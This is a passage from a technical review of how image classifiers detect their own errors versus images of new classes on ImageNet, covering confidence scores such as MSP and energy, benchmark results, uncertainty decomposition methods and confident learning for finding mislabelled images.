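By that standard, MSP was the best of their five scores at catching misclassified ImageNet images, whichever network they used. No score was consistently best on new classes. They also replaced the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of all ID images, with one that accepts 95% of the correctly classified ones. Correctly classified images tend to score higher, so the new threshold is higher and accepts fewer new-class images for every score. MSP improved the most and caught up with the more elaborate scores. The choice of target can therefore change how the scores rank, even on the same new-class images.

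### Why the two targets need different rules

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, compare the best possible rule for each task. To detect errors on known classes, one should accept an image x if

maxₖ P(y = k | x) ≥ 1 − c

where c is the cost of rejecting an image, on a scale where an accepted error costs 1. To detect new classes, one should accept x if

p(x | ID) / p(x | OOD) > (1 − π) / π

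where π is the share of images that are ID. The first rule asks how sure one can be about which known class is correct. The second asks how much more common such an image is among familiar images than among unfamiliar ones.

The two rules can rank images in opposite orders. For example, two equally common classes might have images that fall along a line in bell curves centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Unfamiliar images are spread evenly from −10 to 10. An image at 0 is equally likely to belong to either class, so a failure detector should reject it first. An image at 6 almost certainly belongs to the second class if it belongs to either. But familiar images are about 800 times rarer at 6 than at 0, so a new-class detector should reject the image at 6 first.

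Real scores show the same conflict. Zhu and colleagues measured how well scores from a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 separated right from wrong predictions on known classes. The AUROC was 84.9% for MSP, 77.7% for the maximum logit and 76.8% for energy. They found a similar disadvantage for OOD scores on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50.

### The case for detecting new classes

Yang and colleagues note that people who collect data or want to teach a classifier new classes need new-class detection. In the example with 10,000 images, a perfect failure detector would flag 2,080 images, of which only 100 show new classes. Someone looking for those 100 would also have to sort through 1,980 images of known classes.

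The remedies also differ. A misclassified terrier already has a category, so the classifier may need more training on terriers, while a concert tuba needs a new category. Each retraining changes which terriers the classifier gets wrong, but the tuba remains anomalous as long as the list of classes stays the same.

Guérin and colleagues consider failure detection the better-defined task, because anyone with labelled data can check whether a prediction is right. This argument is good when the labels are reliable, but many ImageNet labels are wrong or incomplete.

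The choice should therefore depend on what happens to a flagged image. For new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues suggest leaving out misclassified ID images, so that flagging them doesn't affect a detector's score. This makes the comparison fairer, but in practice somebody still has to sort those images.

### Building a test set of new classes

A fair test of new-class detection needs unfamiliar objects in images that otherwise look like ImageNet's. If the images come from another source, a detector can succeed by detecting their style. Yang and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 images in 637 classes, from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as ImageNet's. Most of their work was choosing which classes to leave out.

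They first removed the 1,000 known classes and every class above or below them in WordNet. "Frozen dessert", for instance, is not an ImageNet-1k class, but its pictures may show ice cream, which is. They also removed the classes under "organism", because WordNet does not properly connect its biological and everyday categories. Pictures labelled "herbivore" can show cattle, but WordNet does not place cattle under herbivores.

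This left 5,074 candidates, and comparing each with all 1,000 known classes would have taken about five million checks. Yang and colleagues looked only at candidates that share a direct parent with a known class, as an oven does with a microwave, which reduced the work to 13,831 comparisons. They rejected candidates that people could not reliably tell from a known class by sight. For example, a viola looks like a violin unless the two are side by side, and nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver, which is an ImageNet-1k class.

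They also worried that a classifier may learn broader categories than its labels suggest. One trained only on dogs and vehicles might in effect separate animals from vehicles, making a cat an unusual member of a known category. To avoid such cases, they used WordNet to find the broadest categories that still separated the ImageNet-1k classes, and dropped candidates that fell inside them. The manual selection took 20 hours, and a final check for mislabelled images took another six.

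These precautions limit the test's scope. The finished list contains no animals, so it leaves out cases such as a tayra that resembles a weasel. Yang and colleagues also removed the borderline classes, so the results apply to fairly clear-cut new objects.

### A score that wins one task and loses the other

Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1k. In the new-class test, every ImageNet validation image should score above every ImageNet-OOD image. In the failure test, correctly classified ImageNet images should score above both the misclassified ones and ImageNet-OOD images. They also ran the new-class test on OpenImage-O, an earlier set of hand-checked photographs from another source.

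The maximum cosine score is a version of the maximum logit that ignores the length of the feature vector. ViM combines energy with a measure of how far an image's features stray from the main directions in the training data. ReAct and ASH-B alter the network's internal activations before computing a score. The table gives the average AUROC over the 13 networks, in percent.

| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
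| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 84.8 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 65.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 | 55.0 |

ASH-B outperformed MSP by 5.5 points and ViM outperformed it by 4.3 on OpenImage-O, but no score outperformed MSP by more than 0.9 points on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues found that, among the images on which the methods disagreed most, ViM tended to flag texture-like images and ASH-B tended to flag images containing text. They attribute the smaller gains on ImageNet-OOD to its closer visual match with ImageNet.

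The maximum logit beats MSP by 0.7 points at finding new classes but loses by 2.8 points at finding failures, even though a detector should flag ImageNet-OOD images in both tests. Splitting the ImageNet images by whether the network classified them correctly explains the difference.

| AUROC (%) | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct ImageNet images above ImageNet-OOD | 86.9 | 86.3 | 85.4 |
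| Misclassified ImageNet images above ImageNet-OOD | 54.7 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| Correct ImageNet images above misclassified ones | 86.4 | 77.7 | 76.2 |

The maximum logit detects new classes better than MSP because it ranks misclassified ImageNet images higher in confidence, not because it ranks new-class images lower. That higher ranking also makes it worse at detecting wrong predictions.

The new-class AUROC is an average of the first two rows, weighted by the network's accuracy a:

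AUROC = a × (correct above OOD) + (1 − a) × (misclassified above OOD)

At 78% accuracy, this gives 79.8% for MSP and 80.9% for the maximum logit, close to the reported 79.8% and 80.5%. The maximum logit loses about half a point on correctly classified images and gains about 1.6 points on misclassified ones.

At the same accuracy, the classifier gets about 11,000 validation images wrong, about a quarter of the roughly 43,000 images that a failure detector should flag. Weighting the first and third rows accordingly gives 86.8% for MSP and 84.1% for the maximum logit, again almost exactly what Yang and colleagues report. The maximum logit scores lower mostly because of the third row.

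This pattern fits the formulas because when an error comes from strong evidence for two known classes, MSP falls but the highest logit can stay large.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the newer scores bring little practical benefit for either task. Their figures fully support this for failure detection. But new-class detection requires ranking misclassified known images higher, so the maximum logit's small gain on that task is real. The more important result may be that MSP barely separates misclassified ImageNet images from images of new classes, at 54.7%, and even energy reaches only 62.4%.

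Some of those misclassified "ID" images are OOD. Volkov and colleagues found that 3.8% of the validation images, about 1,900, show no ImageNet class. If a network's predictions disagreed with all of their labels, these images would make up about a sixth of the 11,000 misclassified images, and a perfect new-class detector would appear to fail on that sixth.

The low figures for misclassified images also affect comparisons between datasets. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), which studies detectors on classifiers trained with wrong labels, makes the same split. Detectors can look strong on an easy dataset such as CIFAR-10 because the classifier makes few errors there. When errors are more common, the poor separation of misclassified images lowers the overall score.

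### Sensitivity to changes in appearance

A new-class detector should ignore covariate shift, since a sketch of a known object is still in-distribution. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring how often images from a shifted version of ImageNet scored above ImageNet-OOD images. On ImageNet-Sketch, which has sketches of all 1,000 classes, the AUROC was 46% for MSP, 40% for energy, 32% for ViM and 26% for nearest-neighbour distance. All four are below 50%, so sketches of known objects tended to score as less familiar than ordinary pictures of new ones. The results on ImageNet-R were also below 50%, from 48% for MSP to 35% for ReAct.

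Sketches might be further from the training data than images of new objects. To check this, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet picture, using features from a network not trained on ImageNet. They compared groups of renditions and new-class images at similar distances. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the renditions more easily. For MSP, the difference was not statistically clear.

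Zooming in on the ostrich, which the classifier still recognised, changed its ranking much less under MSP than under the other methods. The original photograph outranked 99% of ImageNet-OOD under MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct. After the zoom, it still outranked 95% under MSP, but only 84% under energy and about 61% under ViM and ReAct.

Yang and colleagues also ran the detectors on networks with random, untrained weights. Such a network has learned nothing that could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so every AUROC should be near 50%. The AUROC for ImageNet-OOD was about 50%, but the detectors tended to score blurred ImageNet pictures as unfamiliar, and noisy pictures and renditions as familiar. Some of a score's response to blur or noise can thus come from the design of the network and the score rather than from training. The experiment does not show how much of that response remains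 in a trained network.

Because of this sensitivity, filtering also rejects many images that the classifier labels correctly. Yang and colleagues measured this by setting each threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counting the correctly classified images it also rejected.

| Score | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C (corrupted images) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 18% | 42% | 54% |
| Maximum logit | 18% | 59% | 66% |
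| ViM | 22% | 69% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis | 59% | 80% | 92% |

Every image in this table shows a known class and has a correct prediction, so rejecting it is a mistake under both targets. But a failure detector attached to Averly and Chao's ResNet-50 should flag most ImageNet-Sketch images, because that model got only 24% of them right.

### Later comparisons

These 2023 results are for convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, so the rankings may not hold for newer networks. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) found that the best detectors depend on the network's architecture and training and on the number of classes. The Mahalanobis distance ranked near the bottom in Yang and colleagues' tests. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the family it belongs to was best or within 2.3 points of best on every network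 they tried, although they were testing new-class detection.

MSP's lead in failure detection has held up better. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews later evaluations and reports that elaborate alternatives rarely beat it. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compared scores on 10,000 test images, 708 of which the classifier got wrong. Entropy, which measures how evenly softmax spreads its probability, behaved much like MSP. When each score was used to pick the 5,000 images most likely to be classified correctly, the set picked by entropy contained 8 errors and the set picked by feature distance contained 48.

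Features can still add information that MSP misses. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) found that, for failure detection on ImageNet, most feature distances repeat information already in MSP. Their method discards the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. It then measures how far a new image lies from training images of its predicted class in the remaining directions, and combines that distance with MSP.

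The combination matched or beat MSP in 382 of 385 test conditions, but the gains can be small. Two versions of the same vision transformer gained 0.08 and 0.42 percentage points, and the version with the weaker MSP gained more. The largest improvements came on natural shifts such as ImageNet-R.

### When the recorded failure is a correct prediction

When an image's label is wrong, a failure test can count a correct prediction as a failure and penalise a detector for trusting it. Guo checked the images that one ResNet-50 got "wrong" against Volkov and colleagues' new labels and found that the original label was wrong for 28% of them, compared with 11% of all validation images. The original label was wrong for 61% of the images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got "wrong".

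The share of recorded failures that were really correct predictions could be lower or higher than 28%. A classifier can also be wrong about a mislabelled image, which would lower the share, but it would be higher if some predictions named a second known object that a correct label leaves out.

AURC can magnify the problem, because an error near the top of the ranking counts at almost every cutoff. In the example with ten images, moving the single error from last place to first raised AURC from 0.01 to 0.29. A clear photograph with a wrong label is likely to cause this kind of high-confidence "error". *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) found a case on CIFAR-10 in which the method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking got the better AURC, because of a few high-confidence failures on ambiguous or mislabelled images.

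Nobody appears to have repeated a comparison of failure-detection scores on ImageNet with corrected labels, although researchers have rescored classifiers with them. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), which introduced the ReaL labels, put the error rate of the best models at about 11% with the original labels and 9% with the new ones. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) used ReaL to rescore predictions on 473 validation images, 49 of which had lost their original label. Neither result shows whether MSP would keep its lead over other scores.

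Some of MSP's 8.7-point lead at separating correct from misclassified ImageNet images may come from incomplete labels, so correcting them could narrow it. Suppose a classifier predicts "keyboard" for the picture that shows both a keyboard and a computer mouse but is labelled only "computer mouse". The original label makes this prediction an error, and MSP is likely to flag it because several correct classes share the probability. With complete labels, the prediction is correct and the flag becomes a false alarm. The maximum logit is more likely to accept the image, so the correction would help it and hurt MSP.

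## Using two scores to separate ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones

MSP can be low because a photograph shows both a keyboard and a computer mouse, or because it shows a concert tuba, which has no class of its own. Two scores might separate these cases, one for ambiguity (doubt about which known class is correct) and one for unfamiliarity (how little the image resembles the training data).

Researchers usually call the uncertainty from ambiguous images aleatoric and the uncertainty from unfamiliar ones epistemic. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the part that comes from randomness in the data, which would remain even if one knew the true probability of every label. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. If an image shows a keyboard and a mouse but gets only one label, more pictures of desks won't settle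 which label it gets. But a classifier that is uncertain about woollen cucumbers because it was trained on only ten may improve with more examples.

The two scores give four combinations.

| | Low unfamiliarity | High unfamiliarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low ambiguity | A clear picture of a known class | A new object that resembles one known class, or a known object in an unusual form |
| High ambiguity | Several known objects, or one object that fits several classes | Probably a new object, but possibly a strange picture of known ones |

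MSP flags images in the bottom row and a distance score flags those in the right-hand column, so each score flags a mixture of images from two cells. A tayra whose features match those of weasels still falls in the top-left cell. A mislabelled image can fall in any of the four cells.

### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data, usually from different random starting points. Each member m produces softmax probabilities pₘ, and their average p̄ is the ensemble's prediction. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability: H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ, in bits. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

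H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the predictive entropy. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty of the M members and serves as the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, is the mutual information and serves as the epistemic part. It is zero when all the members give the same probabilities and grows as their predictions diverge.

An invented example has two networks and two classes, "weasel" and "otter". The table gives each network's probability for "weasel".

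| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weasel | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Weasel beside an otter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tayra | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

For the last two images, the average prediction is 0.50 for each class, so both have a predictive entropy of 1 bit and an MSP of 0.50. Splitting the entropy into expected entropy and disagreement distinguishes them. Both networks are unsure about the picture with two animals, so all of its uncertainty is expected entropy. Each network is confident about the tayra, with an entropy of only 0.29 bits, and the other 0.71 bits come from their disagreement. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the same contrast for any number of classes, where either every member spreads its probability over all the classes, or each member is confident but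 different members choose different classes.

The method works only if the networks' predictions differ for unfamiliar objects. If both gave the tayra 0.95 for "weasel", its row would be identical to the real weasel's.

A single network can't replace the ensemble here. Either network alone gives the tayra an entropy of 0.29 bits and the picture with two animals 1 bit, so the unfamiliar animal gets the lower uncertainty score. More generally, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues prove in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) that if two images have similar predictive entropy but one has clearly higher mutual information, at least one member of the ensemble must give that image the lower entropy.

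### Softmax entropy plus feature density

Mukhoti and colleagues' method, DDU, computes both scores from one network. Softmax entropy measures ambiguity, and the density of training features around the image's features measures familiarity.

The first step is to train a classifier that is unlikely to give very different images the same features, a failure known as feature collapse. DDU does this with residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch differences between its inputs.

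After training, one pass through the training images gives the mean and covariance of the features for each class y. These define a bell-shaped density q(z|y) over the features z. The density for a new image is

q(z) = Σ_y q(z|y) q(y)

where q(y) is the share of training images in class y. The Mahalanobis distance uses similar ingredients, but with one covariance for all classes and only the nearest class mean.

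The user then checks the density before the entropy, because ambiguity between known classes has no clear meaning for an object that belongs to none of them. If the density is low, the image is unfamiliar and neither the prediction nor its entropy is reliable. If the density is high, low entropy indicates a clear image and high entropy an ambiguous one.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They added digits with several plausible labels to the standard MNIST collection, called the result Dirty-MNIST, and trained networks on it. Pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST served as the unfamiliar images. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but its values for clothing ranged from low to high. In a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, density separated clothing from digits but not clear digits from ambiguous ones. In two older designs, LeNet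 and VGG-16, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped.

They also used the scores to choose which images to label next, from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Choosing by density brought accuracy to 70% with 240 training images, while choosing by softmax entropy never raised it above about 50%. Ambiguous digits have high entropy, so the entropy method kept selecting them, and training on them improved the network little.

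*Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) calls Dirty-MNIST the main community standard for testing both kinds of uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks, which learn a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. But the test involves telling shirts from digits, which is much easier than telling apart similar animals such as tayras and weasels.

Mukhoti and colleagues got far weaker results on ImageNet. They used ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar images whose makers used a trained ResNet to select difficult cases. The table gives AUROC in percent.

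| Network | Softmax entropy | Energy | DDU density | Mutual information, three networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 50.7 | 53.9 | 59.4 | 55.5 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 50.4 | 54.9 | 63.2 | 58.0 |
| VGG-16 | 50.5 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 56.6 |

Density was the best score on both ResNets, but even at 63%, a sorter using it would still make many mistakes. Mutual information beat the ensemble's predictive entropy by four to six points on all three designs, so removing the part of the entropy due to ambiguity helped a little.

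### Softmax confidence adjusted by a feature score

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, also use two scores, but they combine them into one number for failure detection. They start with MSP because it separates right predictions from wrong ones well, and lower it when the features look unusual. With S as the feature score, high for familiar images, their method, SIRC, computes

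C = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−b(S − a)))

and rejects images with a low C. They set a three standard deviations below the average S of the familiar images, and b to one divided by that standard deviation.

If MSP is 0.99 and S is average, the second factor is 1 + exp(−3), or 1.05, and C is about −0.01. If S is instead six standard deviations below average, the factor is 1 + exp(3), or about 21, and C falls to −0.21. An image with an average S and an MSP of 0.80 gets the same C. Ordinary variation in S hardly changes the ranking, but an extremely low value changes it a lot. A prediction with an MSP of exactly 1 always gets a C of 0, however strange the image's features are.

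Xia and Bouganis trained ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine datasets of unfamiliar images. One version of SIRC computes S from the residual, the part of the feature vector outside the main directions in the training data. The table gives FPR@95, the false positive rate in percent when the threshold keeps 95% of correctly classified images.

| Images that should be rejected | MSP | SIRC with residual |
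| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 56.8 | 11.0 |
| Textures | 36.6 | 19.8 |
| iNaturalist | 33.2 | 33.6 |
| Similar ImageNet classes left out of training | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| Average of all nine unfamiliar sets | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Misclassified images of known classes | 52.1 | 52.1 |

SIRC kept MSP's ability to catch wrong predictions and improved the average on unfamiliar images by about eight points. But noise and textures account for more than four fifths of that gain. SIRC did not improve results on new classes similar to the known ones, which are the hardest to sort.

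Xia and Bouganis point out that mixing the two kinds of uncertainty may not matter if the user wants to reject both misclassified and unfamiliar images. But someone searching for new classes should compare MSP and S side by side, because C can be equally low for an ambiguous photograph and an unfamiliar object.

### Two thresholds instead of one

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) keep the two scores separate and accept an image only if each score passes its own threshold. They tested this on ImageNet with DeiT-B, a vision transformer, using MSP as one score and various OOD scores as the other. Their measure, F1, combines the share of accepted images that are known and correctly classified with the share of known images that are accepted and correctly classified.

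On unfamiliar images similar to ImageNet's, MSP alone scored 70.55 and the best pair scored 70.70. On images less like ImageNet's, MSP alone scored 79.05 and the best pair scored 79.60. These gains are small even though the best thresholds were chosen on the test images, which guarantees that a pair can't score lower than MSP alone.

The average error rate across thresholds (AURC) improved more. Adding the Mahalanobis distance lowered it from 0.241 to 0.226 on the similar images and from 0.098 to 0.077 on the distant ones. These figures again use the most favourable pair of thresholds at each point.

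In practice, users have to choose thresholds before they know what kinds of images will arrive. In a smaller experiment, Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, then tested them on handwritten digits. The pair of scores had an F1 of 26.0, compared with 24.4 for MSP alone. Choosing the thresholds on the digits would have raised the pair's F1 to 31.9, a gain of 5.9 points, whereas adding the second score gained only 1.6.

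### Tests of whether the two scores differ

Two scores can separate ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones only if they measure different things. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, using 12 methods, including ensembles, that produce a range of predictions for each image. They applied the entropy split to each method and measured the rank correlation between the two parts. A rank correlation of 1 means both parts put the images in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

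The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. An image with high "aleatoric" uncertainty nearly always had high "epistemic" uncertainty too, so in a four-cell table, most images would fall in the cells where both scores are high or both are low.

Some correlation is unavoidable. Clear photographs get low values for both parts because the networks all give the right class a probability near 1, so each network is confident and they agree. Ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data, so networks have had less chance to learn them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, well below what they found.

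Other studies had raised the same problem. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro (2022) found that learning either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty affected the other, and that aleatoric estimates were unreliable on unfamiliar data. Ensembles separated the two best. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested the entropy split and a method that predicts a spread for each logit, and neither separated the two. The problem also appears outside image classification. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the rank correlation between the two uncertainties reached 0.91 for one Bayesian model.

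Scores built in different ways can be much less correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary classifier's uncertainty. In object detection and tracking, *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports correlations below 0.1 between two separately built feature-based estimates. These results favour pairs like DDU's over the entropy split. But each score also has to measure what it is supposed to, and low correlation doesn't show that, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with softmax entropy.

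To test how well the scores measured ambiguity, Mucsányi and colleagues compared them with disagreement among the people who produced the ReaL labels. For almost all methods, the rank correlation between the score and that disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46. The Mahalanobis distance had almost no correlation with it, which is desirable for a score of unfamiliarity.

Their test of unfamiliarity is harder to interpret because the "unfamiliar" images were corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, which still show known classes. The Mahalanobis distance performed best, but it was the only method tuned on those corruptions at that strength, and it lost its advantage when they were one step stronger. DDU performed worst, with an AUROC of 67.5%. Neither result shows which score would detect an animal from a new class, such as a tayra. The pair of scores with a correlation of 0.15 is promising,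 but this benchmark doesn't show that it separates ambiguous images from new classes.

### Does epistemic uncertainty disappear with more data?

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* recommends model uncertainty as the "premier method" for OOD detection because it directly measures how much information a model has about a prediction. By its account, epistemic uncertainty should be low on the training data and high elsewhere.

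Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is correct. As familiar data accumulate, fewer models remain plausible, and with unlimited data the uncertainty about the model's parameters vanishes. Epistemic uncertainty would then identify no images as unfamiliar, even though a tuba would still be unfamiliar to a classifier with no tuba class.

To illustrate this, they took the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a final layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. They estimated a distribution over plausible weights for that layer instead of a single set. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and detection performance got worse, approaching that of an ordinary classifier with fixed weights.

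The argument shows that epistemic uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different quantities, but how much the difference matters in practice depends on the model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, only a linear final layer could vary, so data on airplanes, dogs and trucks also fixed its output for every other object. When the whole network can vary, two networks can agree on every ImageNet class and still give different answers for a tayra, because the training data doesn't determine that answer. Adding more images of weasels and otters may not remove this disagreement, though the networks may also agree on the tayra from the start.

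Recent results suggest that some of it remains after training on all of ImageNet. In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues compared methods on a ResNet-50, with Textures and iNaturalist as the unfamiliar data. Ensembles and some methods that predict a set of possible distributions clearly beat a single network at detecting unfamiliar images, but the single network was highly competitive at rejecting wrong predictions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), which discusses Li and colleagues' critique, found that mutual information was the best of three epistemic measures with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, but warns that this may depend on the kind of shift. These tests don't answer the objection in principle, but they show that ensembles can be useful with the amounts of data people have.

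This objection does not apply to feature density. More training images improve the estimate of where familiar features lie, and the density elsewhere can stay low. But the method can fail when a new object has the same features as a known one, as the dogs did in the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks.

That weakness also limits any combination of features and softmax confidence, because the network computes its logits from the features. Li and colleagues rescaled the Mahalanobis distance and MSP and tested their sum. The sum beat each score alone on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

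Adding the two scores loses information, because an ambiguous image with ordinary features can get the same sum as a confidently classified image with strange features. Another rule might therefore work where a sum fails. But SIRC uses a curved boundary and Li, Sha and colleagues use two thresholds, and both methods show a similar pattern, with larger gains on visually distinct images and little or none on new classes that resemble known ones. The shape of the rule therefore seems to matter less than whether the features differ between ambiguous and unfamiliar images.

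The most useful pair of scores for sorting flagged images is probably softmax entropy or MSP with a feature distance computed separately, preferably from a network with broad pretraining. If an image has high ambiguity but ordinary features, the first thing to check is whether it shows several known objects or could belong to two similar classes. Strange features are a weaker clue, because an odd example of a known class, such as a woollen cucumber, can have them as well as an object from an unknown class, such as a tuba. None of these experiments measured how often the four combinations of high and low scores would put a flagged ImageNet image in the right group, so the pair is better used to decide what to check first than to assign a final category.

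## Checking whether the label is wrong

A classifier can disagree with a label because the image is hard or because the label is wrong. The classifier is wrong if it calls the woollen cucumber a sock, but right if it calls the image labelled "pier" a suspension bridge. Telling these cases apart takes evidence about the label, either from a method that compares labels with predictions or from people who look at the image again.

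### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe an automatic method for finding labels that a classifier confidently rejects.

The check starts with held-out predictions, meaning predictions for images the classifier did not train on. A large network can memorise a wrong label and repeat it, so its predictions on its own training images are little help in finding wrong labels. To check a training set, Northcutt and colleagues split it into four parts and predict the labels of each part with a network trained on the other three. ImageNet's validation images need no split, because ImageNet classifiers don't normally train on them.

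The second step sets a threshold for each class. The threshold for class j is the average probability that the classifier gives to j among the images labelled j:

tⱼ = (1/nⱼ) Σ pⱼ(x)

Here nⱼ is the number of images labelled j, and the sum runs over those images. Classes that the classifier usually recognises with confidence get higher thresholds than difficult ones.

The third step fills in a count matrix, with a row for each label and a column for each suspected true class. An image labelled i goes into column j if its probability for j reaches tⱼ. If several classes reach their thresholds, the image goes into the column of the most probable one. If none does, the image is not counted. The flagged list consists of the images whose suspected class differs from their label.

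An invented example has eight photographs of snakes and two classes.

| Photograph | Label | p(sidewinder) | p(horned viper) | Suspected class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sidewinder | 0.95 | 0.05 | Sidewinder |
| 2 | Sidewinder | 0.90 | 0.10 | Sidewinder |
| 3 | Sidewinder | 0.85 | 0.15 | Sidewinder |
| 4 | Sidewinder | 0.10 | 0.90 | Horned viper (flagged) |
| 5 | Horned viper | 0.10 | 0.90 | Horned viper |
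| 6 | Horned viper | 0.25 | 0.75 | Horned viper |
| 7 | Horned viper | 0.60 | 0.40 | None |
| 8 | Horned viper | 0.85 | 0.15 | Sidewinder (flagged) |

The threshold for "sidewinder" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10, which is 0.70. The threshold for "horned viper" is the average of 0.90, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.15, which is 0.55. The count matrix is therefore:

| Label | Suspected sidewinder | Suspected horned viper |
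| --- | --- | --- |
| Sidewinder | 3 | 1 |
| Horned viper | 1 | 2 |

The classifier disagrees with three labels, but the method flags only two of them. It leaves out photograph 7 because the classifier gives "sidewinder" a probability of 0.60, which is lower than it usually gives for sidewinders, so the photograph may just be a hard picture of a horned viper.

The matrix also gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Its second row counts only three of the four photographs labelled "horned viper", so the user scales the counts in that row up to 1.33 and 2.67, which add up to four. The estimated error rate is (1 + 1.33)/8, or 29%, which is about two photographs. In another version of the method, the user flags that many images, starting with the lowest margins. The margin is the probability of the label minus the highest probability of any other class. It is −0.80 for photograph 4, −0.70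 for photograph 8 and −0.20 for photograph 7, so this version also flags photographs 4 and 8.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds the label errors exactly under certain conditions. One is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the particular image. That is unlikely to hold strictly on ImageNet, where a distant or half-hidden snake is surely easier to mislabel than a clear one.

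The count matrix can also miss unfamiliar objects. A snake from a third species could get the same probabilities as photograph 7, and the matrix would leave it out too. Northcutt and colleagues consider this an advantage because images from unknown classes then don't distort the counts. But someone searching for unfamiliar objects can't rely on the flagged list to include them, even though their labels are always wrong.

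### How many flags people confirmed

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the margin version to ImageNet's validation set with a ResNet-50. It flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 images. Five Mechanical Turk workers then compared each flagged image with examples of its original class and of the class the network predicted, and said which of the two they saw.

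| Workers' verdict | Images |
| --- | --- |
| Original label | 2,524 |
| Suggested label instead | 1,428 |
| Both | 597 |
| Neither | 293 |
| No majority | 598 |

The study counts every row except the first as an error, so the workers confirmed 2,916 flags, or 54%. In 597 of those images, the workers saw both classes, so the original label is incomplete but not wrong. If those images don't count as errors, the confirmed share falls to 43%.

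Some false alarms across the study's datasets were unusual views of the right object, such as a close crop of part of an old sewing machine and a runway seen from inside an airplane. Hard images probably make up more of the flagged list when label errors are rare. On CIFAR-10, where most labels are right, the workers confirmed label errors in only 54 of the 275 flagged images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors that confident learning flags and those that people recognise.

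To find out what the method had missed, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review one flagged and one unflagged image from each class, where a class had both. The experts looked up unfamiliar classes and spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with the workers' five. They found a problem with 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Because there are far more unflagged images, Northcutt and colleagues conclude that closer to 20% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong.

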